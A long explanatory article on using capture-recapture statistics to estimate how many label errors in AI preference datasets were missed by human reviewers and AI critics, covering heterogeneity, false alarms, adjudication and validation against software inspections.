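Let p be the chance that detector A finds a particular error and q the chance that detector B finds it. Both can vary from error to error. If E[p] is the average of p over all N errors, A finds about N × E[p] errors and B finds about N × E[q]. They both find about N × E[pq]. Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula shows what the estimate tends to as the dataset grows:

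N × E[p] × E[q] / E[pq]

In the example, E[p] and E[q] are both 0.45. E[pq] is the average of 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.325. The formula gives 400 × 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.325, or 249.

The estimate is right if p and q are uncorrelated, because E[pq] then equals E[p] × E[q]. It is too low if they are positively correlated and too high if they are negatively correlated, as with detectors that specialize in different errors. Smaller differences in difficulty bias the estimate less. For example, if both detectors found 60% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, the estimate would be 360.

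Differences in difficulty also don't bias the estimate if they affect only one detector. Suppose B reads a random half of the dataset and finds every error in it. B then has a 50% chance of finding any given error, easy or hard. If B finds 200 errors, including 90 of A's 180, the estimate is 180 × 200 / 90 = 400.

### What makes a preference error hard to see?

Some errors require specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with Japanese business etiquette or with a particular Python library.

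Errors are also harder to find when responses are long. If one false sentence in a 600-word response decides the comparison, a reviewer has to check much more text than in the Nebraska pair. Reviewers under time pressure will probably check some sentences and skim the rest.

Fluent writing removes clues, such as garbled sentences, that might make a reviewer suspicious. A wrong date in a fluent paragraph looks just like a correct one, so to catch the error the reviewer must already know the date or decide to look it up. Errors within a single subject also differ in how hard they are to find, as the planted and naturally caught bugs did in OpenAI's critic study.

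The estimate depends partly on whether errors that are hard for one detector to find are also hard for the other. A long response may tire a human reviewer without affecting an AI critic much, which would keep the correlation between p and q low. Both may miss an error that repeats a popular misconception, which would raise the correlation.

### Estimating each type of error separately

The simplest remedy is to sort the confirmed errors into types, apply the formula to each type, and add the results. Statisticians call this stratification. It works perfectly in the example:

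- Easy errors: 160 × 160 / 128 = 200
- Hard errors: 20 × 20 / 2 = 200

The method assumes that the errors within each group are equally easy to find, or at least that any remaining differences don't affect both detectors in the same way. The developer also needs to sort the errors by something that doesn't depend on who found them, such as prompt topic or response length. *The stratified Petersen estimator with a known number of unread tags* (1999) groups animals by when or where researchers caught them, and applies the method to salmon returning to a river in British Columbia.

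Grouping leaves less data for each estimate. The estimate for the hard errors depends on only two errors that both detectors found. If they had shared one, the estimate would be 400, and if they had shared none, which would happen about 13% of the time, there would be no estimate. Chapman's correction gives 146 hard errors, with an interval of 23 to 269, but the lower end is impossible because the detectors have already found 38. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) point out in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* that adding more features makes the groups even smaller.

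The sorting also has to be very accurate. The next table shows the expected total if a developer sorts only some of the errors correctly, with the same share correct for easy and hard errors.

| Share of errors in the right group | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 50% (random sorting) | 249 |
| 75% | 252 |
| 90% | 264 |
| 99% | 339 |
| 100% | 400 |

At 90%, the "hard" group contains 180 hard errors and 20 easy ones. The 20 easy errors account for about 13 of the 15 shared finds, so the formula treats the whole group as fairly easy to find. Grouping errors by a feature such as length, which is only loosely related to difficulty, would therefore remove little of the bias in a dataset like this one.

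### Models that use several features

A developer can model how the chance of finding an error changes with its features, which statisticians call covariates, instead of dividing errors into groups. For example, the model can use the exact length of a response, so the developer doesn't have to choose a cutoff for "long" responses.

Das and Kennedy (2021), in *drpop*, a guide to their software, explain one version of this approach. For known errors with similar features, the developer estimates three shares: those that A found (s_A), those that B found (s_B) and those that both found (s_AB). The chance that at least one detector finds an error of this kind is then:

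g = s_AB / (s_A × s_B)

In the example, the two detectors found 38 hard errors in total. Each found 20, including 2 that both found, so g is (2/38) / (20/38 × 20/38) = 0.19. Each hard error found therefore represents about 5.3 real ones (1 / 0.19), and the 38 together represent 200. For the easy errors, g is 0.96, so the 192 found also represent 200.

With many features, the developer would use machine learning to estimate the shares, and any mistakes in them would carry over to the total. Das and Kennedy reduce this problem with a "doubly robust" estimator. It gives each known error the following weight and adds up the weights:

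(1 / g) × (A / s_A + B / s_B − AB / s_AB)

Here A is 1 if detector A found the error and 0 if it didn't, and B works the same way for detector B. In the example, a hard error that only one detector found gets a weight of 10, while one that both found gets −80, because overlap is a sign that few errors remain. The total for the hard errors is 36 × 10 − 2 × 80, which is again 200.

Mistakes in the estimated shares affect the total mostly through products of two mistakes. If two quantities are each off by 10%, the product of those mistakes is only about 1%. The estimator stays close to the truth if at least one of s_A and s_B is accurate and at least one of s_AB and g is accurate.

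The detectors still have to be independent among errors with the same features. Das and Kennedy give the example of two hospitals whose patient lists overlap less than chance would predict, because people tend to go to the nearest hospital. Among people who live in the same place, the lists may well be independent. For preference errors, the developer would need features that account for most of the difference in difficulty. If the features leave out specialist knowledge, double robustness does not correct for the omission.

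Features may also be missing from some records. A developer can measure the length of every response, but may not know which errors require specialist knowledge until someone has judged them. Dulce Rubio and colleagues extend the method to records with missing features. They use it to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from October 7, 2023 to June 30, 2024, from three lists with incomplete demographic details. Their estimate is 59,441 deaths (95% interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official figure and about 10% below previous estimates.

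### Hidden classes of easy and hard errors

If no recorded feature explains the difficulty, a developer can assume that the errors belong to hidden groups, such as easy and hard, and estimate the groups from the detection histories. Statisticians call this a latent class model. It assumes that the detectors are independent within each class. The chance that A and C find an error and B misses it is then:

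(share easy) × (A finds easy) × (B misses easy) × (C finds easy) + the same product for hard errors

Software fits the model by starting with a guess about the classes. It uses each known error's detection history to calculate how likely that error is to be easy to find, and estimates how many errors in each class no detector found. It then updates the detection rates and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

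Three detectors are not enough to estimate the total number of errors when there are two classes, easy and hard, because the model has eight unknowns (the total, the share of easy errors and six detection rates) but only seven observed counts. Four detectors give 15 counts for ten unknowns. For the related case of equally skilled detectors, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) proved in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that a model needs at least twice as many detectors as classes.

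*Estimating the size of a closed population* (2021) describes more flexible models, in which some detectors can be dependent within a class and the model's parameters can vary with recorded features. But as Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain, a model with enough classes can reproduce any pattern of detection histories, so the developer has to limit the number of classes to get an estimate. By setting this limit, the developer makes an assumption about the errors nobody found, but it is unclear what that assumption is.

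### Models that fit equally well can give different totals

*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of how detection difficulty varies can predict essentially the same data for populations of very different sizes, so even a huge sample may not show which model is right.

Holzmann and colleagues replied that the data do determine the total if the analyst commits to one family of models, such as two classes. In a response printed with their paper, Link accepted the proof but questioned how anyone would know which family to choose. The response includes an example with four samples, which translates easily to label errors. Suppose four equally skilled detectors find 325 errors:

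| Number of detectors that found the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 140 | 90 | 60 | 35 |

In one model, three quarters of the errors each have a 25% chance of being found by any given detector, and the rest each have a 75% chance. This model fits the table exactly and gives a total of about 427 errors, so the detectors missed 102. In the other model, the chances follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution and are close to zero for many errors. It also fits the table exactly, but gives a total of 640 errors, with 315 missed. If the dataset were a hundred times larger, the second total would still be 50% higher than the first.

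The total number of errors may still be impossible to determine even if every error has some minimum chance of being found. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the total cannot be determined without extra conditions, and considered such a minimum as one of them. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives a counterexample in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six samples. Two models make identical predictions for the observed data, but for every 100 animals caught, one implies that 15 were missed and the other implies 22. In a second example, with five samples, the models' predictions differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, but they imply 83 and 156 missed animals.

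Holzmann and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but their result is of limited help with preference data because nobody knows how the difficulty of label errors is distributed. Link recommends measuring what makes some errors harder to find and including those features as covariates. A developer can then examine the assumption by asking whether the chosen features explain why reviewers miss errors.

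### Chao's lower bound

The data can be used to estimate the smallest plausible number of missed errors more reliably than the number itself. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, studied models that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution of detection probabilities. They showed that one standard way of fitting these models gives a lower bound on the share missed.

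The best-known lower bound comes from Anne Chao. It uses only f₁ and f₂, the numbers of errors found once and twice. With T detectors:

missed errors ≥ (T − 1) / T × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example of easy and hard errors, f₁ is 100 and f₂ is 130, so the bound is 1/2 × 100² / 260, or about 19. This is the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate because the two detectors are equally good.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the bound using the idea from Good and Turing that also underlies sample coverage. The explanation is easiest to follow using odds, meaning the chance that a detector finds an error divided by the chance that it misses the error.

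1. The odds for all the missed errors add up to about f₁ / T, which is 50 here.
2. The average odds for the errors found once are about 2 × f₂ / [(T − 1) × f₁], which is 2.6.
3. Missed errors should be at least as hard to find as those found once, so their average odds should be no higher than 2.6.
4. There must therefore be at least 50 / 2.6, or about 19, missed errors.

The bound is close to the true number if the missed errors are about as hard to find as those found once, however much the easier errors vary. Here, 64 of the 100 errors found once are easy, but 162 of the 170 missed errors are hard. The missed errors' average odds are only about 0.3, so the bound is far too low.

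More detectors would help, because hardly any easy errors would be found only once. The next table keeps the detection rates at 80% and 10%:

| Independent detectors | Missed by all | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 19 |
| 5 | 118 | 72 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 |

Ten runs of one language model would not count as ten detectors, since their mistakes are so similar.

The formula also assumes that the detectors are equally skilled. When they aren't, its lower bound can be too high. In the main invented dataset, where B finds more errors than A, the bound is 1/2 × 200² / (2 × 60), or 167 missed errors, but the detectors would have missed only 140 if all errors were equally easy to find. With detector C included, the formula gives 133 missed errors, which is between the independence model's 101 and the saturated model's 252, but this bound could also be too high.

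Chance can also push the bound above the true number. The original 1987 formula leaves out the factor (T − 1) / T, and Chao recommends it when there are at least five samples and capture rates are low. For the penned rabbits, it gave an almost exactly correct total of 134. Chao also applied it to 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxicabs. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and five were above 420.

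### Errors that no detector can find

Errors that neither detector can find, where p and q are both zero, never enter the counts, so no overlap method can include them. Holzmann and colleagues had to exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that every member of the population is observable in principle. Even Chao's lower bound on the number of missed errors would be zero if at least two detectors found each known error, no matter how many errors none of them could find.

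Errors with a tiny chance of detection are almost as troublesome as those with none. If the detectors together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain kind of error, each one they find represents about 1,000 real ones, so a single find can change the estimate greatly. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, therefore suggest estimating only the part of the population whose chance of appearing on at least one list meets a stated minimum.

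The reasoning is that data can reveal a group of errors only if some of its members are found. Suppose 5% of 400 errors are of a particular kind. If each has a 20% chance of being found by at least one detector, the detectors' lists have a more than 98% chance of including at least one of them. If each has a 1% chance of being found, that chance falls to 18%, and the developer will probably never learn that this kind of error exists.

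This approach gives more reliable estimates because it is easier to count only the errors whose chance of being found is above a threshold. In the example, each hard error has a 19% chance of being found by at least one detector. A developer who set the threshold at 20% would correctly report 200 errors but leave out the 200 hard ones. The report would have to state the threshold, and readers would have to remember that errors below it can still affect the reward model.

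To count errors that neither detector can recognize, a developer needs reviewers with knowledge that both detectors lack. A reviewer who has worked in Japan might find 20 wrong etiquette labels that A and B had accepted. That would prove A and B share a blind spot, but the developer couldn't estimate how many similar errors remain from one reviewer's list. An estimate would require a second reviewer with the same kind of knowledge, and an adjudicator who could confirm that both were right.

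## What happens when detectors raise false alarms?

So far, adjudication has confirmed every error in the invented dataset. Suppose instead that detector B, the AI critic, flags 300 pairs and the developer counts them all without checking. B's list then contains its 200 real finds and 100 false alarms. Detector A, the human reviewer, has no false alarms, so the overlap is still 60. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate rises from 400 to:

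120 × 300 / 60 = 600

The estimated number of errors that A and B both missed rises from 140 to 240. B's precision is 200 / 300, or two thirds, and the new estimate of 600 total errors is the original 400 divided by two thirds. The same calculation works for any precision, because false alarms lengthen B's list without adding to the overlap. If A also had 30 false alarms, none of them shared with B, A's precision would be 80% and the estimated total would be 150 × 300 / 60 = 750, which is 400 divided by both precisions.

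Takamatsu and colleagues derived this relationship for the case where one list is complete, such as the index they compared with a text search. If the index lists all C real items and the search reports T items, of which M are real, the estimated total is C × T / M. Dividing this estimate by the true total, C, gives T / M, which is 1 divided by the search's precision.

The number of real items the search missed does not affect this ratio. The simple search found only 16% of the items, and its estimate was 22% too high. A more careful search found 45%, but its estimate was still 14% too high because its precision was 87.4%.

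When neither list is complete, the estimate equals the true total divided by B's precision only if A's list contains no false alarms, B's false alarms match nothing on A's list, and the formula gives the right total once the false alarms are removed. The last condition fails if the detectors are dependent. With an odds ratio of 3, for example, the dataset would contain 680 errors, and B's false alarms would raise the estimate from 400 to 600, which happens to be closer to the true total.

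Detectors can also raise the same false alarms. If A and B both wrongly flagged the same 20 correct pairs, their lists would grow to 140 and 220 and the overlap to 80. The estimated total would be 385, and the estimated number missed would fall from 140 to 105.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found a false alarm that every detector shared. They had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models look for security flaws in small programs. One program contained a function that looked like a database query but only printed its text. In all 25 runs on that program, the models reported that an attacker could use the function to tamper with a database, although there was none.

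### Why errors flagged only once matter most

Most of the models' questionable findings were much less consistent than the findings a scanner also reported. Tal and colleagues ran each configuration five times on ten programs and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, their company's scanner, which gives the same results every time. Of the 158 model findings that matched the scanner's, 134 came up in every run. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 came up in only one run and 22 in all five.

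The difference was partly due to a few models. One configuration produced 60 unmatched findings, 37 of them in a single run, while another produced five and repeated all of them at least once. Some unmatched findings may also be correct. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that the scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real.

If false alarms usually come from only one reviewer, they cause the most trouble for methods that estimate how many errors everyone missed from the number that only one reviewer found. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that rare species "carry nearly all the information about the undetected species". A misread gene sequence can look like a rare species, just as a false alarm can look like a real error that only one reviewer caught.

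In the earlier example of 50 reviewers, 150 of the 260 known errors were each found by only one person, and the estimate that allowed for unequal difficulty was 428 errors. If 50 false alarms got through adjudication, each from a different reviewer, that estimate would rise to about 601, which is more than three extra errors per false alarm.

The developer can't solve this by discarding everything found only once. With no single finds left, the formula would give an estimate of zero missed errors. Real errors can also be found only once. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans by a system that uses a language model to look for software bugs. The scans produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Of five known bugs, the ten scans together found four, but a typical scan found only one.

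A less drastic remedy is to estimate how many of the single finds are real. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a method by Chiu and Chao, who treat the numbers of species seen two, three and four times as reliable and use them to predict how many should have been seen once. Any species seen once beyond that number are probably misreadings. For label errors, this would work only if the same false alarm rarely occurred twice, and the shared false alarm in Tal and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that.

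### Counting changes in the majority verdict

In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017) developed another solution for data checked by crowd workers. Each worker marks each record in a small random batch as correct or faulty. The goal is to estimate how many more errors an unlimited number of workers would find.

Chung and colleagues first simulated 1,000 pairs of records, of which 100 were duplicates. The workers completed 100 tasks of 20 pairs each, caught 90% of the duplicates they saw and raised no false alarms. They reported duplicates 180 times, covering 83 different duplicates, 30 of which were found only once. The basic coverage formula estimates 83 / (1 − 30/180), or 99.6 duplicates, almost exactly the true total of 100.

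They then let the workers wrongly mark 1% of the good pairs as duplicates. Because good pairs greatly outnumbered duplicates, this produced 19 false duplicates. The number of pairs marked once rose to 46, and the total number of marks rose to 208. The estimate became (83 + 19) / (1 − 46/208), or 131, which is about 30% too high.

Their first attempt at a fix was to ignore pairs marked once and treat those marked twice as if they had been marked once. This helps only if workers rarely make the same mistake, and the developer has to guess how many marks to ignore. Chung and colleagues therefore stopped counting errors and counted changes in the majority verdict instead, which they call switches. Their "switch" estimator works as follows:

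1. Assume that every record is correct.
2. Update the majority verdict after each vote. A tie counts as a switch, and so does a first vote of "faulty".
3. Count a new switch as seen once, and count it again each time a later vote leaves the verdict unchanged. If the verdict changes back, start counting a new switch.
4. Ignore votes of "correct" that come before a record's first switch.
5. Use the coverage formula on these counts to estimate the total number of switches, and subtract the switches that have already happened.
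6. If the number of records with a "faulty" verdict has been rising, add the expected switches to "faulty". If it has been falling, subtract the expected switches to "correct".

The table follows a correct record that the first worker wrongly marks as faulty:

| Vote | Faulty votes | Correct votes | What the method counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1 | 0 | First switch, seen once |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | Second switch, seen once |
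| Correct | 1 | 2 | Second switch, seen twice |
| Correct | 1 | 3 | Second switch, seen three times |

The older formula would count this record as an error found once, no matter how many workers called it correct. The switch estimator uses their votes as evidence that the verdict has settled.

Chung and colleagues tested the method with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who received three cents per task of ten records. For the first two datasets, a program had already compared spellings and left only the pairs that were hard to classify.

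| Dataset | What workers looked for | Items | True errors | Workers' main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Duplicate listings | 1,264 pairs | 12 | False alarms |
| Products | The same product on Amazon and Google | 13,022 pairs | 607 | Missed matches |
| Addresses | Badly formatted addresses | 1,000 addresses | 90 | Both |

For the restaurants, the switch estimate followed the true number of errors closely and needed fewer tasks than a simple majority vote. The method that ignored single marks failed because of the many false alarms. For the products, the method that ignored single marks did reasonably well for about 1,200 tasks, then became much less accurate as several workers made the same mistakes on a few difficult pairs. The switch estimate was the most accurate for the products. For the addresses, the switch estimate was too high at first and approached the true number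 only after workers began to outvote the early false alarms.

These results are averages over ten random orderings of the workers, so a developer with a single ordering should expect a less steady estimate. In simulations without false alarms, the older formula was the most accurate. When more than half of the workers' flags were false, the majority vote was slightly better than the switch estimator.

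The method also assumes that the majority will eventually be right about every record. It therefore estimates how many labels a large crowd would vote to change, which could be far fewer than the number of wrong labels. If most reviewers accept a false claim about Japanese etiquette, the verdict on that label will never switch. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot estimate errors that are very hard to detect.

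### Estimating false alarms and missed errors together

A developer can also estimate the detectors' false alarm rates instead of assuming they are zero. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists judged whether patients were fit for surgery.

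For preference data, the method would treat every pair as belonging to one of two hidden classes, wrong label or correct label. Software fits this model the same way as the one with hidden classes of easy and hard errors, often starting from the majority verdict. Unlike that model, this one also estimates each detector's false alarm rate and uses the pairs that no detector flagged.

Two detectors do not provide enough data to estimate the number of errors when either can raise false alarms. Detector A flagged 120 of the 10,000 pairs and B flagged 300. Both flagged 60, only A flagged 60, only B flagged 240 and neither flagged 9,640. These four counts must sum to 10,000, so only three are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the share of wrong labels, two detection rates and two false alarm rates. The counts are fitted exactly by a solution with 400 errors, in which B wrongly flags about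 1% of the correct labels, and by another with 600 errors and no false alarms.

Walter and Irwig (1988) count the unknowns this way for several designs in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. They describe capture-recapture as the case where both false alarm rates are zero, which leaves three unknowns for three counts.

| Design | Free counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
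| Two detectors | 3 | 5 |
| Two detectors, no false alarms | 3 | 3 |
| Three detectors | 7 | 7 |
| Four detectors | 15 | 9 |
| Two detectors, two groups of pairs | 6 | 6 |

Their example with three detectors comes from the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers looked for a thickening of the membrane around the lungs. At least one reader reported it in 179 men, but for 103 of them only one reader did. The model that allows for false alarms estimates that about 91 men (5.4%) had the condition and that all three readers missed only about two of them. The three-detector independence model, which assumes every report is correct, estimates about 213 affected men, with 34 missed. The estimate that allows for false alarms is more believable here, but it is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval of about 15 to 168 men.

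The last row of the table is a design from Hui and Walter (1980), *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Two detectors are enough if they review two groups of pairs with different shares of wrong labels and each detector's detection and false alarm rates are the same in both groups. If 2,000 of the invented pairs contain 240 wrong labels and the other 8,000 contain 160, A would flag 72 pairs in the first group and 48 in the second, while B would flag about 138 and 162. B would flag 1.9 times as many pairs as A in the first group and 3.4 times as many in the second, because correct labels, and therefore false alarms, are more common there. If neither detector raised false alarms, this ratio would be the same in both groups.

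Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from two groups of people. The model estimated that 2.7% of the group from a school district and 71.7% of the group from a sanatorium study were infected. It also estimated that the first test missed 3.4% of infections and the second missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. This is only a partial check, since those patients came from the same sanatorium study.

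Preference data are unlikely to contain such different groups. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the groups have similar rates. A group with more errors may also have errors that are harder to detect, which would make detection rates differ between groups.

All of these models assume that the detectors are independent given the true label. If two detectors tend to miss the same errors, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy, and Walter and Irwig note that the estimated error rates are then too low. With four detectors, a developer can use the six spare counts to test the model's fit, but the test often fails to detect a problem. Lewis and Torgerson explain that the model can include terms for dependence, but each one uses up a spare count.

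Independence is especially doubtful when the detectors are language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption and concludes that the data can then give only a range, not a single estimate. The statistical model also has a second solution, in which wrong and correct labels are swapped. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses between the two solutions by agreement with the majority of AI judges, which helps only if the majority is usually right.

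A hidden class treated as false alarms may contain real errors. *On estimating the size of overcoverage with the latent class model* (2020) criticizes a method for population lists that treats one class as people who should not be on any list, because people who belong to the population but rarely appear on lists would also end up in that class. In preference data, a rarely flagged pair could similarly be a false alarm or a real error that is hard to see. A person can often tell which it is by reading the pair, but not from the flags alone.

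### When do two flags count as the same find?

Even when a developer matches flags by pair ID, detectors may have flagged the same pair for different reasons. Suppose a label is wrong because of a false date. If A flagged the pair for the date and B flagged it for the tone of the preferred response, B's flag is correct but for the wrong reason.

If 15 of the 60 shared finds are like this, removing them from the overlap but leaving both lists unchanged would raise the estimate to 120 × 200 / 45, or 533. That would be a mistake, because A and B did flag the same wrong labels. The developer could reasonably require a valid reason for every find, but would then have to apply that rule to B's whole list. If a quarter of B's 200 finds had bad reasons, the list would shrink to 150, and the estimate would be 120 × 150 / 45, which is 400 again.

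A count of response flaws also depends on how strict the matching rule is. Tal and colleagues credited a model with finding one of the scanner's flaws if it reported the same type of flaw anywhere in the program. They counted an unmatched finding as a repeat only if it had the same type, file and line number. A model that reported one problem on slightly different lines in different runs would therefore seem to have found several problems once each. This may explain part of the difference in consistency between matched and unmatched findings.

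Statistical agencies have the same difficulty when they compare a census with a survey, since they often have to match people by name and date of birth. Having clerks check a sample of the links is a flexible but expensive way to measure matching errors. In *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) instead estimate how often matching goes wrong from the number of links each record has. If one list is complete, a record with no link must have a missed match, and a record with two links must have at least one false match. Without a complete list, their method needs further assumptions. For response flaws, it is simpler to have detectors mark the exact words that are wrong and to decide in advance how much two marked passages must overlap to count as a match.

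### Checking the flags

Adjudicating every flag is usually much cheaper than adjudicating the whole dataset. A and B flagged 360 different pairs. At ten minutes a pair and $130 an hour, checking them would take 60 hours and cost $7,800, compared with about $211,000 for the pairs on neither list of real finds. The cost depends heavily on precision. If only 5% of B's flags were real, the developer would have to check 4,000 flags to find the same 200 errors, which would cost about $87,000. In that case, the developer could instead check a random sample of the flags to estimate B's precision and correct the total.

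Adjudicating only what A or B flagged follows a design often used in medical research. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, Walter notes that doctors usually perform the confirming test only on people with at least one positive result, and considers the case where everyone has had two initial tests.

Adjudicators make mistakes too. If they accept 10 of B's 100 false alarms, the estimate rises from 400 to 420. If they reject a tenth of the real errors on each list, including a tenth of the shared ones, the estimate falls to 108 × 180 / 54 = 360, the number of errors these adjudicators would recognize.

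What adjudicators see first can cause both kinds of mistake. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a language model with and without showing it an earlier label. The model corrected 21.6% of one set of wrong labels when it didn't see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it did. In another set of 219 cases, it chose the right answer in 167 without seeing a label, but changed 17 of those answers to match a wrong label when shown one. The version with the label also differed in other ways, so the label may not account for the whole effect. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it about the bias removed the problem.

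The estimate of missed errors may be too low if adjudicators see the stored label and keep it despite a real error, or too high if they see only the critic's complaint and accept a false alarm. People are also influenced by what they are shown. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers' judgments shifted toward a language model's suggestions, but leaves open whether experts would resist them better.

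The simplest protection is to hide the stored label and the flag from the adjudicator, mix flagged pairs with unflagged ones, and ask which response is better. But without the critique, an adjudicator may miss the flaw it describes. Adjudicators can therefore give a first verdict without the critique, like the annotators in *WhoSaidIt*, and a second one after reading it. The developer can then calculate the total from each set of verdicts and compare the two to see how much the critique changes the estimate.

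Experts will still disagree about some pairs. Suppose they split on 50 pairs besides the 260 confirmed errors. Both detectors flagged 5 of these, only A flagged 5, and only B flagged 40. If the developer leaves them out, the estimate stays at 400. Counting them all as errors gives 130 × 245 / 65, or 490. The 50 disputed pairs raise the estimate by 90 because most of them appear on only one detector's list.

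Some of these splits may have no right answer because the two responses are about equally good. Dawid and Skene's model cannot resolve such cases, since it assumes that every item belongs to a definite class. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine AI judges' ratings, shows that when quality varies continuously, the model's estimates converge on the best-fitting set of classes, however much data it has. A developer should therefore decide before adjudication how many experts must agree to reverse a label. The developer should also leave the labels on near-ties unchanged and report how the total changes under a stricter or looser rule.

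## How accurate have such estimates been when the true count was known?

Most developers who estimate missed errors will never learn the true number, so researchers have to test the method on data whose total they already know, such as Chao's penned rabbits. For mistakes in written material, the longest record of such tests comes from software inspection, where the estimates were usually too low, especially with only two or three inspectors.

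### Inspections of documents with known defects

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared six estimators on requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. The data came from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had each worked alone to find defects in the documents. Two documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, were written for teaching, and two others described satellite ground software. The experimenters revised the documents slightly for a second round, so Briand and colleagues counted eight documents. Each had 15 to 29 known defects and at least six inspectors.

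To see how team size affected accuracy, they formed every possible smaller team from the inspectors who had read each document (six inspectors, for example, make 15 pairs) and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

The median estimates were consistently too low. With three inspectors, even the best estimator had a median error of more than 27%, and Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough for teams of fewer than four. With four or more, the estimators they recommended had median errors between 5% and 16%. For most estimators, the error fell quickly as the number of inspectors rose to four, then barely changed.

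They recommended the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978. It allows some defects to be harder to find than others but assumes that the inspectors are equally skilled. If only one of T inspectors found a defect, it would disappear from the list without that inspector. Removing one inspector therefore shortens the list by f₁ / T defects on average, where f₁ is the number of defects found once. The simplest version of the jackknife assumes that the number of missed defects is inversely proportional to the number of inspectors. With D for the number of different defects found, this gives:

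N = D + f₁ × (T − 1) / T

In the earlier example, four equally skilled detectors found 325 errors, 140 of them found by only one detector. The jackknife formula gives 325 + 140 × 3/4, or 430 errors. That is close to the lower of the two totals, 427 and 640, given by models that fitted those counts exactly. The jackknife estimate still depends on a guess about how hard the hardest errors are to find.

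Anne Chao's estimators had medians closer to the true count in these tests, but they were occasionally far off, with the largest overestimates about four times the true number. Chao's formula for defects of unequal difficulty also produced no estimate for about 5% of five-person teams, because no defect had been found by exactly two people. The jackknife never failed with four or more inspectors.

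An error of 5% to 16% in the estimated total number of defects means a larger percentage error in the number missed, because the inspectors had already found most of the defects. Suppose the invented dataset really contains 400 errors, of which detectors A and B found 260. If the estimated total were 16% too low, it would be 336, and the estimated number of missed errors, which is what a developer cares about, would be 76 instead of 140, or 46% too low.

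### Fifteen predicted, ninety-nine missed

Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, published results for 16 separate inspections from the same NASA experiments, each with six to eight reviewers. The estimator assumes that all defects are equally easy to find but lets reviewers differ in skill, like the independence model that gave 431 errors for detectors A, B and C. Adding up Padberg's figures shows how much the estimates missed:

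| Document | Inspections | Known defects | Found | Missed | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 4 | 120 | 89 | 31 | 5 |
| Parking garage | 4 | 112 | 82 | 30 | 6 |
| First NASA document | 4 | 66 | 46 | 20 | 1 |
| Second NASA document | 4 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 3 |
| **All** | **16** | **358** | **259** | **99** | **15** |

The estimated totals add up to 274 defects, 23% below the true count. But they account for only 15 of the 99 defects that the reviewers missed.

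In seven inspections, the estimate implied that the reviewers had found every defect, but they had done so in only two. In the worst case, they had found 6 of 18 defects, and the estimate was 6. Padberg considers the good estimates coincidental because these methods tend to give totals only slightly above the number found, and the reviewers in those inspections had found nearly all the defects.

Half of the inspections gave each reviewer a particular perspective, so that different people looked for different types of defects. The estimates for these inspections accounted for only 7 of 43 missed defects, about the same share as in the others (8 of 56). Specialized reviewers should find fewer defects in common, which would raise the estimate, so giving reviewers different tasks evidently did not make their misses independent.

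### Attempts to correct the shortfall

If estimates are always too low by a similar amount, a developer could raise them by that amount. In a follow-up study published in 2000, Briand and colleagues tried to correct estimates using the errors from earlier inspections. They found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. They also varied the number of defects in a document from 6 to 24 and again recommended the jackknife. As an alternative that takes little effort, they mention research in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. The median error of those guesses was zero, but individual guesses can still be far off.

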